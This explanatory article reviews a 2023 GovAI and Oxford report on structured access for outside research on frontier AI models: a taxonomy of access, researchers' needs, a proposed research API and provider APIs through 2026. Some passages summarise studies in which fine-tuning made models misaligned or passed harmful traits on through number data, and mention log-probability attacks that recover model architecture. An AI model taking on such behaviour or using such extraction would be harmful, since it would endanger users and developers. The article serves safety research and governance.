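# Structured access for outside research on frontier AI models: the 2023 GovAI and Oxford report

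## What structured access is, and the kinds of access the report distinguishes

Structured access lets outsiders use or study an artificial intelligence (AI) model through an interface that its developer controls, while the model stays on the developer's servers. The main alternative is to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, examine its internals and retrain it, and the developer cannot get them back.

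In 2023, developers released the best-known frontier models (the most capable at the time) without their weights. OpenAI offered GPT-4, and Google offered PaLM 2, only through chatbots and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program send requests to a model and receive results. Restricting access this way protects the developer's business, makes the model harder to copy, and lets the developer watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible. But it also limits outside research, because a safety researcher who can only type prompts can't retrain a model to see how its behaviour changes, or read the numbers inside it while it answers.

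*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) was an attempt to work out what access would be enough for outside research. Bucknall and Trager studied how limited access to frontier models was affecting research, and which kinds of access researchers in different areas considered most important. Benjamin Bucknall did the work as a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. Robert Trager belonged to GovAI and to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Trager proposed the project, supervised it and gave feedback, while Bucknall set its direction, analysed the literature, held the interviews and wrote the text. They published it on 27 October 2023.

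Both rest on a standard the report calls minimal sufficient access, which is the least access a researcher needs to do a given project. This varies by project, so nobody can apply the standard without first listing the possible kinds of access. The first part of the report therefore sets out a taxonomy of them.

### Shevlane's definition

The term "structured access" comes from Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). He defines it as a developer using technical measures, and often paperwork and approvals as well, to build "a controlled interaction" between the system and its user. What Shevlane calls use controls are meant to keep the user from doing harm with the system, deliberately or by accident. Modification and reproduction controls are meant to keep the user from getting around that restriction by modifying the system or building another one like it. A developer can build a use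 control into the model itself by training it so that it never learns some dangerous skill. Use controls can also be procedural. For example, a developer who doesn't want a model giving medical diagnoses can vet applicants and turn away anyone who plans to use it for that.

Shevlane argues for structured access on the grounds that a model is both information and a tool. A developer who controls only the information has little control over how the tool is used, because a user with too little of the information can't run the model at all and a user with enough can run it for any purpose. For example, Microsoft worried that its chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive outputs, so it published the model without the last piece of code for producing text, but users could find substitute code online. Information also spreads, and no one can take it back. If people use the model through an interface,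 the developer can set rules, check whether users follow them, and withdraw a capability that causes problems, as OpenAI could with its GPT-3 API.

Taken literally, the second half of the definition seems to rule out much research, since many researchers want to modify a model or find out how it works. Shevlane suggests that the developer could authorise some modifications and carry them out without handing over the model. To analyse a model's inner workings, a researcher could upload a tool, have the developer run it, and get back the results. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's shorter piece for GovAI, adds access to copies of the model from earlier stages of training, and special logins that give researchers more access than paying customers. He leaves open how much a developer can expose before an attacker could steal the model.

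He also raises the worry that structured access leaves the developer to decide who gets access. He replies that governments could require a minimum level of access for outside researchers, or that independent bodies could set the terms. That seems right, but these are possibilities, and nothing in the definition itself requires a developer to give anyone access.

### The 19 forms of access

A rough picture of how a language model produces text makes the taxonomy easier to follow. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers (its embedding). These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running total called the residual stream. Inside a layer, attention patterns determine how much each position in the text draws on the others, and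 artificial neurons output values called activations. After the last layer, every token in the vocabulary has a raw score (its logit). A sampling algorithm uses these scores to pick the next token, and the process repeats.

A researcher could get in at any of these points. Bucknall and Trager sort the possibilities into five categories.

| Category | Forms of access | What the researcher sends | What comes back |
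|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A.1 basic sampling; A.2 logits and probabilities; A.3 sampling algorithms | Prompts and settings | Text, and with A.2 the scores of candidate tokens |
| Fine-tuning | B.1 supervised; B.2 custom loss; B.3 reinforcement learning | Training examples, a loss function or a reward signal | A retrained model to query |
| Inspecting | C.1 parameters; C.2 activations and attention; C.3 gradients; C.4 embeddings and residual stream; C.5 custom function insertion | An input and a place in the model to read | The values at that place, or a result computed from them |
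| Modifying | D.1 parameters; D.2 activations and attention; D.3 embeddings and residual stream; D.4 custom function insertion | An input and a change to make inside the model | The output of the altered run |
| Meta | E.1 training data; E.2 training snapshots; E.3 model families; E.4 model information | A request or a query | Data, facts about the model, or further models |

### Sampling, and what logits add

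Basic sampling means sending prompts and collecting the answers. Unlike with a chatbot, a program sends the prompts, so a researcher can put thousands of questions to the model overnight. The other two forms involve the scores the model gives to possible next words. A.2 shows the researcher these scores, and A.3 lets the researcher choose how the model's software uses them to pick a word, for instance by adjusting the temperature, which makes the output more or less random.

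The relation between logits, temperature and probability is a formula called the softmax. If token i has logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of picking it is

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles every exponent, and the probabilities become about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The favourite gains and the outsider nearly vanishes. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the token with the highest logit every time.

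Suppose a researcher wants the probability of the third token at temperature 1. With access to the logits, one query gives the answer, 0.090. Without them, the researcher has to send the same prompt repeatedly and count how often the third token appears. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true probability and n is the number of samples. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.0001, or about 820 samples, and that error is still large relative to 0.09. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 82,000 samples.

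Real services provide less complete and less exact information than this. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the model endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities above), and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A researcher may therefore be unable to get the probability of a very unlikely answer. The values also vary between identical requests, because a provider's servers process many users' requests together and on different chips, so in practice researchers average a few queries.

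Even so, the same study shows how useful the scores can be. It aimed to detect when providers change a model without telling anyone. The team sent a single letter, "x", asked for one token back, and compared the average log probabilities from two different times. On a test set of small, deliberate changes to open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Run hourly at GPT-4.1's prices, it would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only the text of the answers. It was also the most accurate of the three, though only modestly more accurate than the $332 method.

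### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. In the supervised form (B.1), the researcher supplies examples of inputs with the desired outputs. With a custom loss (B.2), the researcher also supplies the formula that scores the model's errors, which makes it possible to penalise a particular behaviour. Bucknall and Trager include in this category the option to freeze parts of the model so that training doesn't change them. Reinforcement learning (B.3) replaces the examples with a reward signal. It often requires several rounds of training, additional models that estimate what people would prefer, and human raters, so it is the hardest of the three to offer through an interface.

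None of this requires the researcher to see the model's weights. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, ran their main experiments on OpenAI's closed models. They first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model's answers harmful on unrelated subjects too. They had this model generate sequences of numbers, and removed 34 numbers with dark associations, such as 666. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers that remained. About 10% of that copy's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the control models, and some called for crime or violence. Sampling alone could not have revealed this, because the finding is about what training does to a model.

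### Inspecting and modifying internals

Inspecting a model means reading values from inside it while it runs, or reading its parameters (weights). Researchers can also inspect gradients, which give the direction and amount by which training would change each parameter for a given input and loss function. C.3 lets the researcher see those changes without applying them. Modifying a model, in Bucknall and Trager's sense, means changing a value in place during a run and observing the effect on the output.

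Researchers can modify a model without being able to inspect it. In ablation, for example, a researcher switches off part of a model by setting its values to zero, or to their average, to learn what that part contributes. The researcher can submit a request such as "zero out this component and run these 500 prompts", then compare the 500 answers with the model's normal ones. If the model can no longer add but still writes good French, the researcher has learned something about what the component does without ever seeing the values that the zeros replaced.

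C.5, the insertion of the researcher's own calculations, is used mainly for probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict some property of the text from a model's activations. To test whether a certain layer carries information about whether a statement is true, for example, a researcher sends the developer a thousand labeled statements and the code for the probe. The developer's machine runs the model on each statement, trains the probe on the activations from some of them, and tests it on the rest. The researcher gets back an accuracy score, and the activations never leave the developer's machine. A score well above chance shows that the layer carries the information. Bucknall and Trager's example studies for this form of access include a 2022 study by Collin Burns and colleagues, which recovered answers to yes-or-no questions from activations without any labels.

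These two cases matter for the whole scheme because they separate the scientific value of access from what a developer most wants to guard, though not completely. Someone who can ask to ablate a particular component in the twelfth layer knows that the model has a twelfth layer. A simple probe has one coefficient for each activation it reads, so handing over the trained probe would reveal the layer's width.

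*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a shared service for experiments on large models, built partly to meet the need that Bucknall and Trager had described. A researcher writes ordinary code. The software turns it into a file that specifies which internal values to read, change or compute with, sends the file to a server that already has the model loaded, and returns only the values the researcher has marked for saving. In one demonstration, the prompt is "The truth is the", and the code sets three neurons in one layer of a Llama model to 10. The model then outputs something with the opposite meaning, like "lie". The code doesn't read the neurons' earlier values, though choosing those three presumably required reading some values beforehand. The service hosts only open-weight models, so it shows that researchers can do this work remotely, but not whether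 a company could offer it on a secret model without leaks.

Some studies need permission both to inspect a model and to modify it. The experiment on emergent misalignment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) began by fine-tuning an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial data, after which 40.7% of its answers counted as misaligned, up from none. The researchers had already inspected the original model's activations to find a direction that corresponds to honesty. They then modified the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered, pushing them in that direction, which cut the misaligned share to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. The model's score on an honesty test rose from 46.2% to 79.4% or 74.6%, higher than the original model's 56.3%.

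### Data, snapshots, families and information

The fifth category, which Bucknall and Trager label "meta", covers what surrounds a model. Access to training data (E.1) can range from the full dataset down to a few general facts about it. They imagine an intermediate option, a service that answers a limited number of queries about whether a given string of text was in the data. This would be enough to check whether the model had been trained on the questions in a test.

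Training snapshots (E.2) are versions of the model saved at different stages of training. They let a researcher see when a behaviour appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models for the same spillover from narrow fine-tuning to general misbehaviour, and found it consistently in only two. The models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping early avoided the problem while keeping more than 90% of the performance on the task. Someone who sees only the finished model would miss this, and the paper ends with a request that API providers expose their training snapshots.

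A model family (E.3) is a set of related models that differ systematically in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning. Researchers use families to study how abilities change with scale and, more generally, to identify what causes a change in behaviour. If two models differ in five ways, any of the five could explain a difference in their behaviour.

Model information (E.4), one of the 19 items, covers architecture, size and training procedure. The number experiment shows why researchers keep asking for it. Teacher models passed traits on only to student models that had started from the same initial weights. The one apparent exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which influenced each other. Cloud and colleagues explain this by saying the two models had the same starting point. They had to rely on reports for this, though a line of documentation from OpenAI would have settled it.

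### Where the taxonomy falls short

Bucknall and Trager built their list for transformer language models and say it only partly applies to other systems. For example, it includes the residual stream, which is a feature of transformers. The entries also vary widely in scope. "Model information" could mean a parameter count or a complete account of how the company trained the model, and a developer might be willing to share one but never the other.

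The report also does not rank the forms of access by depth or risk. A company deciding what to offer first would find that inconvenient, but I think a ranking would have been hard to defend. Ablation without inspection, for example, is supposedly deeper access but reveals less. Later papers that rank access from black-box to white-box differ on where some forms belong. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning on custom data in the middle of the scale, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate class off the scale.

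The forms of access are also hard to treat as independent. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out that access to one component can let a user extract information about another. The standard example is log probabilities, which attackers have used to work out the width of a commercial model and recover one of its layers. A developer who grants A.2 may therefore also be granting a little of C.1 and E.4.

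The same position paper, which Bucknall co-wrote, calls existing taxonomies provisional because future models may allow new kinds of access. The list that Charnock and colleagues drew up just over a year later includes new kinds, such as access to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before an answer), versions of the model without training to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. It also includes the number of days an evaluator gets, which isn't a property of the model.

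## What 66 papers and 12 interviews showed about researchers' needs

The taxonomy lists the kinds of access a researcher could ask for. To find out which kinds researchers need, Bucknall and Trager counted how many published safety papers had used each one, and they interviewed 12 researchers about their work.

### The literature analysis

They collected the papers between 3 and 7 April 2023. They began with work published since 2020 by five organisations: Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build frontier models, and Redwood Research and Conjecture, two smaller groups working on AI safety. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they took only papers with certain tags on the companies' websites, such as "interpretability" or "robustness". They then read the abstracts and dropped anything that wasn't mainly about making AI systems safe. They also dropped surveys, opinion pieces, philosophy,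 papers mainly about reinforcement learning systems, and papers that gave too little detail about the models. This left 30 papers. They applied the same filter to papers that cited these 30 and added another 36.

The report sorts the 66 papers into four areas. Alignment research aims to make a model's behaviour fit what its users want, for example by making it more honest or less toxic. Evaluation research develops tests of a model's abilities or safety. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Robustness research tries to make models work reliably under attack or on data unlike their training data.

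They also recorded how each team got its models. In the table below, "internal" means that the authors or their employer had built the model. Open-weight models are the ones Bucknall and Trager call open-source.

| Research area | Internal | Open-weight | API | Mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
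| Robustness | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 32 | 22 | 6 | 6 | 66 |

Six of the papers relied on an API alone. Five of these were evaluations, and none was about alignment or interpretability. This is roughly what one would expect from the APIs of the time, which let researchers send prompts and sometimes do simple fine-tuning, but never let them see a model's internals.

The kind of model researchers used depended largely on where they worked. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 used only internal models. Of the 18 from universities, ten used only open-weight models, five used only an API, two used a mixture and one used an internal model. Ten more papers were collaborations between companies and universities. The remaining paper, by independent researchers, also counts as using an internal model because they had built their own, so an internal model needn't be a frontier model. Bucknall and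 Trager note that most interpretability research used small toy models, some with a single layer and as few as four attention heads.

Almost every paper sampled from a model. Almost 75% of the alignment papers fine-tuned one, which would be 14 of the 19. Interpretability papers did most of the inspecting and modifying of model internals, and worked with activations slightly more often than with other parts. Alignment and evaluation papers often used model families. Robustness papers stood out for using logits and supervised fine-tuning, but there were only seven of them, so a single paper changes the percentage by 14 points.

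### The interviews

Of the 12 interviewees, six worked on alignment, four on evaluations and two on interpretability. Five were senior researchers, five were PhD students and two were junior researchers without a PhD. Six worked at universities, four worked at AI companies and two were university researchers on sabbatical at companies. Most interviews lasted about half an hour. Bucknall and Trager picked out noteworthy quotes from the transcripts and grouped them into seven themes.

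The first theme was that access often determines which projects researchers take on. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, made this point. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and would have had to give up the project without a practical way to fine-tune. Fine-tuning the largest open-weight models was too expensive and complicated. Another wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. OpenAI's API offered only supervised fine-tuning. The same researcher's team had got mediocre results from a project on models that improve using their own feedback, but began to reconsider it when ChatGPT became available through the API.

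Eight interviewees complained that API providers shared too little information about their models. One said people complained that OpenAI would swap a model halfway through a study without telling them. Another's team didn't know how OpenAI's fine-tuning worked, so they guessed, then used that guess to choose the training method for a second model.

Bucknall and Trager also cite a case in which a guess of this kind went wrong. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a researcher who writes as janus described how OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 kept producing nearly the same output. When asked whether bugs are real, it repeatedly replied that there was no one answer. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it gave 97 noticeably more often than other numbers. Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, and discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months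 before learning that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model.

OpenAI later published an account of how it trained its models, which readers quoted in the discussion of *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. The company had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that mode collapse was worse in this model than in models trained with RLHF.

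Bucknall and Trager slightly overstate the case when they write that the correction made janus's explanations irrelevant. The observations still stood, and some of the top-rated outputs may have come from models that had gone through RLHF. Jan Leike of OpenAI said the outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". So even with the documentation, outsiders couldn't rule out that RLHF had indirectly caused the behaviour.

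The third theme was that basic sampling is enough for some research, mainly evaluations, because these look at what a model does with a given input. But one PhD student pointed out that experiments through an API become expensive when the results have to be statistically significant.

The fourth theme was that some research depends on having the largest models. Seven of the 12 interviewees brought up emergent abilities, which large models have and smaller ones lack. One wanted to understand how models handle variable binding. If a user says that X stands for sunflowers, for example, the model has to keep track of this when later asked about X. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had little trouble with this, but an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters struggled. The interviewee doubted that it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that could barely do the task.

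Bucknall and Trager are fairly hopeful about research on emergent abilities, because much of it needs only sampling and perhaps access to a model family. But I don't think this helps with variable binding, because explaining the mechanism requires access to the internals of the models that companies guard most closely.

The fifth theme was that interviewees working on alignment and interpretability relied on knowing a model's architecture, while those working on evaluations mostly didn't, as long as it was a language model that produced text from prompts. The sixth was that interpretability needs the deepest access of any area. One interviewee said "you'd need everything", including full access to the code.

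Interviewees agreed that interpretability was immature and might become important for evaluations, but disagreed about how likely that was. One hoped that researchers might find something like a "truthfulness network" inside a model, which would let them measure its truthfulness without running a million samples, but said the idea was unrealistic. Another compared the field to neuroscience, which they said had barely progressed in 30 years at explaining how the brain works.

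Bucknall and Trager see one advantage in this immaturity. They argue that poor access to large models wasn't holding interpretability back because its methods weren't yet practical on such models, though the interviewee with the variable-binding problem would presumably disagree.

### The four findings

Bucknall and Trager drew four conclusions from the papers and interviews together:

- Limited access prevents some research. This is clearest for work on abilities that only the largest models have.
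- Missing information about models limits what researchers can conclude. They can show that a model has some ability, but often can't explain why.
- Basic sampling is enough for many current evaluations, but may not be for evaluations of future models.
- Interpretability could become crucial for judging models' abilities and safety. If it does, outside researchers will need some way to work with sensitive internals.

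The third finding assumes that researchers can sample from the model automatically and in large quantities, and that they have suitable information about it. Some interviewees also wanted to fine-tune models for evaluations, because some abilities may appear only after further training. Evaluators may also need to check the training data to explain a result rather than just report it. One interviewee couldn't tell whether a worrying behaviour reflected how the model generalises or was just picked up from examples in the training data.

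### Can most research do without the weights?

Bucknall and Trager conclude that needs vary greatly between research areas. They do not report that most of these needs can be met without releasing a model's weights, and they did not count how many of the 66 papers described work that could have been done without them.

Their data offer some support for the idea. Besides the finding on evaluations, the report charts the forms of access that are essential to at least some valuable and currently practical projects. The chart includes 14 of the 19 forms in the taxonomy, and only one of these, inspecting the parameters, by definition means seeing the weights. A developer could in principle provide the other 13 by running the researcher's requests on its own servers or by sharing information.

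This would be harder in practice than the count suggests. Bucknall and Trager point out that someone with comprehensive access to activations can work out a model's weights, at least approximately, without much difficulty. One interviewee said that some interpretability work involves calculations equivalent to seeing the parameters. But another interviewee's team looked for the part of a model to edit to change its answer to a question, and never needed to read the weights. The team could have sent its algorithm to an API to run the search there, although, as with ablation, this would have revealed a lot about the architecture.

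Of the 66 papers, 54 (82%) used only internal or open-weight models, which allow complete access. This is the main evidence that researchers need such access, but using one of these models doesn't show that a researcher needed its internals. Five evaluation papers used internal models, even though evaluation papers usually required little more than sampling and model families. People at a company with its own model will naturally use it. Researchers who build a toy model to take apart do need complete access to it, but they don't need a frontier developer to release anything.

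The papers also underrepresent needs that went unmet. A university researcher who wanted to study GPT-4's activations in 2023 had no way to do it, so the project never became a paper and doesn't appear in the table. The interviews show that researchers did abandon projects for lack of access, but 12 interviews are too few to estimate how many. The 54 papers may therefore overstate the need for complete access to the models they used, and the sample as a whole understates the need for deeper access to frontier models.

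The university papers are somewhat more informative, because university researchers mostly had to choose between an API and an open-weight model. Ten papers used only open-weight models, while five used only an API. This suggests that APIs often lacked something the researchers wanted, but the numbers are small, and open-weight models have other advantages, such as not changing without notice.

If we assume, very crudely, that all 25 interpretability papers needed the weights and the other 41 did not, then 62% of the sample could have been done without the weights. That would count as "most", but the figure depends heavily on how many interpretability papers were in the sample. The search started from five organisations, and two of them, Anthropic and Conjecture, published a good deal of interpretability research. Starting from groups that specialise in evaluations would probably have produced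 a higher percentage, even with researchers' needs unchanged.

The sample has other weaknesses. Companies produced 37 of the 66 papers, and their staff have the least trouble getting access to models. The 36 papers added later all cite at least one of the first 30, so they probably lean towards the same topics. The conclusions about robustness are the weakest. They rest on seven papers, at least three of which deal with models that handle images, although the taxonomy is for language models. None of the interviewees worked mainly on robustness, so nobody from the field could confirm that robustness research needs fine-tuning and gradients.

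Releasing the weights wouldn't meet every need either. Researchers still wouldn't know what data a model had learned from or how the company had trained it, which is information many interviewees asked for. One of the 19 alignment papers, by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, studied ways of building human preferences into a model's initial training, which neither an API nor a download of a finished model would have made possible.

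Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, came closer to testing the claim directly in *The Use of Open Models in Research*. They found 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used open-weight models in ways that required the weights, and compared them with 137 that used closed models. About 67% of the first group involved fine-tuning, and for these they checked case by case whether OpenAI's fine-tuning API would have been enough. Usually it wouldn't have been, because the researchers used techniques the API didn't offer or more data than it accepted.

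The team sorted what researchers did with models into eight categories. Five, including compressing and merging models, required access to the weights. Fine-tuning models and examining their internals mostly required the weights too, but prompting did not. Researchers did almost nothing with closed models except prompt them. The team had to search specifically for papers that had fine-tuned a closed model, and found eight.

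This is good evidence that access to weights makes more kinds of research possible, but it doesn't show what share of all research uses that access either, because Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open-weight model. Many of the papers also had little to do with safety and were about, for instance, making models cheaper to run or better at chemistry.

The standard of comparison was the API that OpenAI actually offered. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that companies could in theory give researchers much more control over closed models, and explain that companies have commercial reasons not to. Whether most research needs the weights therefore depends a great deal on the API. A lot of research needs them given the APIs that companies have offered, and much less would if companies built the best API they could, though it's unclear how much less. *Open Problems in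 Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unresolved which research methods are possible at each level of access, and *Beyond Release* (2025) calls for more work on matching access to the most urgent research.

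## The proposed research API, its safeguards and what providers now offer

Researchers' need for weights depends heavily on what an API allows, so Bucknall and Trager end by recommending that developers build a "research API", an interface that gives vetted researchers more access than paying customers get. A developer could run it on the same system as its commercial API or set it up separately. A separate service may be better where researchers get sensitive access, since heavy security checks would slow the commercial API down.

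### The five features

The research API would allow large-scale sampling, as commercial APIs already did, and add five features.

The first item on the list is model information, which covers which model researchers are querying, how large it is, how the company fine-tuned it and what data it was trained on. Researchers could then explain a model's behavior with more confidence. The danger is proliferation, the spread of dangerous abilities to other developers. Even disclosing a model's size could encourage others to build one as large. Bucknall and Trager would therefore give such information only to the most trusted researchers, who would have to keep it confidential, and they admit that this could prevent some results from being published. Less detail is sometimes enough. For example, researchers studying how abilities grow with scale may need to know only how much bigger one model is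 than another.

Access to logits would particularly help robustness research. Researchers also need output probabilities to calculate two standard measures of a language model. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. Perplexity is e raised to that average. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 every time, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Being able to choose the sampling algorithm matters because a model may behave well at one setting and badly at another. Bucknall and Trager give no particular warning about this feature, but researchers later showed that logits can be used to work out some details of a model's architecture.

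Version stability means keeping a model available after its successors are released, so that other researchers can repeat experiments or compare old and new models. The 2023 GovAI and Oxford report names no danger from this either.

They ask companies to offer at least supervised fine-tuning, and more flexible forms to trusted researchers who can show that they need them. They also want companies to explain how their fine-tuning works, which they think may not be too sensitive because it needn't reveal anything about the underlying model. They say little about the risk of fine-tuning, though the GPT-4.1 experiments described earlier show that retraining can make a safe model harmful.

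The last feature is access to model families, which help researchers isolate what causes an ability. Bucknall and Trager worry that this, too, could help others build dangerous models, and suggest varying how much access each researcher gets.

### What companies offered in 2023 and 2026

Bucknall and Trager recorded what three companies' APIs offered on 10 August 2023. The table compares this with the situation in late 2026 and has a separate row for sampling settings.

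| Feature | August 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model information | None of the three gave architecture, size or training details | Still very limited; what companies tell vetted researchers privately is unclear |
| Logits | OpenAI: log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. Anthropic and Google: none | OpenAI: none for GPT-6 Astra. Google: up to five tokens in 2025, unclear for its newest models. Anthropic: unclear |
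| Sampling settings | All three: temperature and similar settings | OpenAI: no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic: removed. Google: at least two models ignore them |
| Version stability | Not recorded | OpenAI: normally six months' notice of retirement. Anthropic: at least 60 days. Google: minimum notice unclear |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI: supervised, on base GPT-3 models only. Anthropic: customers could register interest. Google: none | OpenAI: closed to new customers and ending for the rest. Anthropic and Google: unclear |
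| Model families | OpenAI: four sizes of GPT-3. Anthropic: Claude 2 and a smaller model. Google: none | All three: several models at once, but how they differ in size and training is unclear |

Researchers now have less access to sampling data and controls. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not return log probabilities or accept custom values for temperature or top_p, a setting that restricts the choice to the most likely tokens. Anthropic removed both settings, along with the similar top_k, from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says such parameters no longer apply to current models and advises customers to steer the model with prompts instead. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the same three settings, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's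 migration guide.

Google, by contrast, offered no log probabilities in 2023 but later added them. A 2025 version of its *Content generation parameters* lists them for up to five candidate tokens. With GPT-6 Astra, researchers must again estimate probabilities from repeated samples, and only at the level of randomness OpenAI has chosen.

Access to fine-tuning grew after 2023 and then shrank. OpenAI extended it to far stronger models, including GPT-4.1, but on 7 May 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. In July it also excluded those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training. It is unclear whether OpenAI will still arrange fine-tuning for selected researchers.

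OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4.1 and every fine-tuned version of it on 14 January 2027. Outsiders will then be unable to repeat the experiment in which GPT-4.1 passed on harmful behaviour through number sequences, unless OpenAI makes an exception, as it sometimes does by selling dedicated capacity for models it has shut down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced this shutdown only three months ahead. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice.

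Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name. That is short compared with the time it can take to run, publish and independently check a study. The company acknowledges that retirement takes models away from researchers in the middle of their work. It has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could restore access, and it hopes to make old models available again. Claude Opus 3 has remained available on request since its retirement.

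Google permanently deactivates retired models. It guaranteed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, would stay available until at least 16 October 2026. Preview models can disappear much faster. On 11 November 2025, Google listed two preview video models for shutdown the next day. In the Google developer forum post *Need default temperature/top_p/top_k values for gemini-pro-vision model*, an academic trying to reproduce earlier experiments asked other users for the retired model's default settings, which could no longer be queried.

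Companies have done better at making clear which model a customer is using. OpenAI, for instance, warns that the name "chat-latest" points to a model it regularly replaces. But in January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to training data, source code and internal test results as "highly limited". OpenAI also sells GPT-6 in several versions but distinguishes them in its changelog by price and ability, so a researcher can't tell whether they differ only in size. That may make them less useful for research than the four sizes of GPT-3 were.

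### The safeguards and their costs

Bucknall and Trager's main safeguard is "differentiated access", which would give many researchers shallow access and a few deeper access. Those few would first have to earn more trust, perhaps by signing confidentiality agreements and showing that their computer security was good enough. Even the most trusted would get only the access their project needed. A board could weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each application.

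Bucknall and Trager want this board to be independent of the company's own research, which is a weaker requirement than independence from the company. A board of the company's lawyers and executives might qualify, and it could still reject a project likely to embarrass the company. They acknowledge that someone would have to decide what counts as research, who belongs in each tier and how to make these decisions fairly.

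OpenAI now runs similar programmes for people who want to use a model in their work. Security specialists can apply to its Daybreak programme, which has one tier for general defensive work and another, with separate approval, for models trained for tasks such as testing whether an attack works. OpenAI also vets organisations that want its life sciences models. These programmes show that a company can manage tiers of access. In 2023 OpenAI also gave researchers subsidised access to its ordinary API. It is unclear what that subsidy now covers, or whether Anthropic or Google has a programme that gives outside researchers deeper access than customers get.

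Another safeguard is to run a researcher's code without exposing the model. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, had proposed letting outsiders write their code on a mock version of a system and then running it on the real one. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how this worked at the video platform Dailymotion. The company put its data on a secure server and gave researchers mock data in the same form. The researchers proposed to test whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos and sent their code, which the company reviewed and allowed to run. Without seeing the real data, they found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

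This protects the company well but also lets it reject any question it dislikes. Beers and Toner suggest that legislators could require companies to accept important research. Without such a law, the technology removes one excuse for refusing access, but a company can still refuse.

Bucknall and Trager's last suggestion is a trusted organisation to act as an intermediary between developers and researchers. It could set common rules for access, decide who gets it, or even host joint safety research. They warn that such a body could break competition law, make it harder for newcomers to enter the field, or give the leading companies even more power.

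They concede that access would still have drawbacks. Each additional way into a model gives thieves another possible way to steal it. A company may not want to pay for the computing power that experiments use if it gets nothing in return. The law may forbid sharing some of the training data. Even the shallowest access makes imitation possible. By 2023, several groups had cheaply improved weaker models by fine-tuning them on the outputs of stronger ones. But an imitator can already do this through a commercial API, so the risk of imitation is a weak reason to keep vetted researchers out.

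### Why the proposal leaves out model internals

The research API would cover, at least in part, nine of the 14 forms of access that Bucknall and Trager consider essential to some worthwhile research. It would not let anyone inspect or modify a model's internals, which rules out the other five: inspecting parameters, activations and gradients, and modifying parameters and activations. Interpretability research depends on these five more than any other area does.

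They give two reasons for excluding access to internals: internals are sensitive, and the methods that use them are immature. Activations can reveal the weights, but that risk doesn't justify restricting every kind of access equally. Ablation on request, for example, would expose some of the architecture but no activations. The immaturity of the methods is only a reason to delay access.

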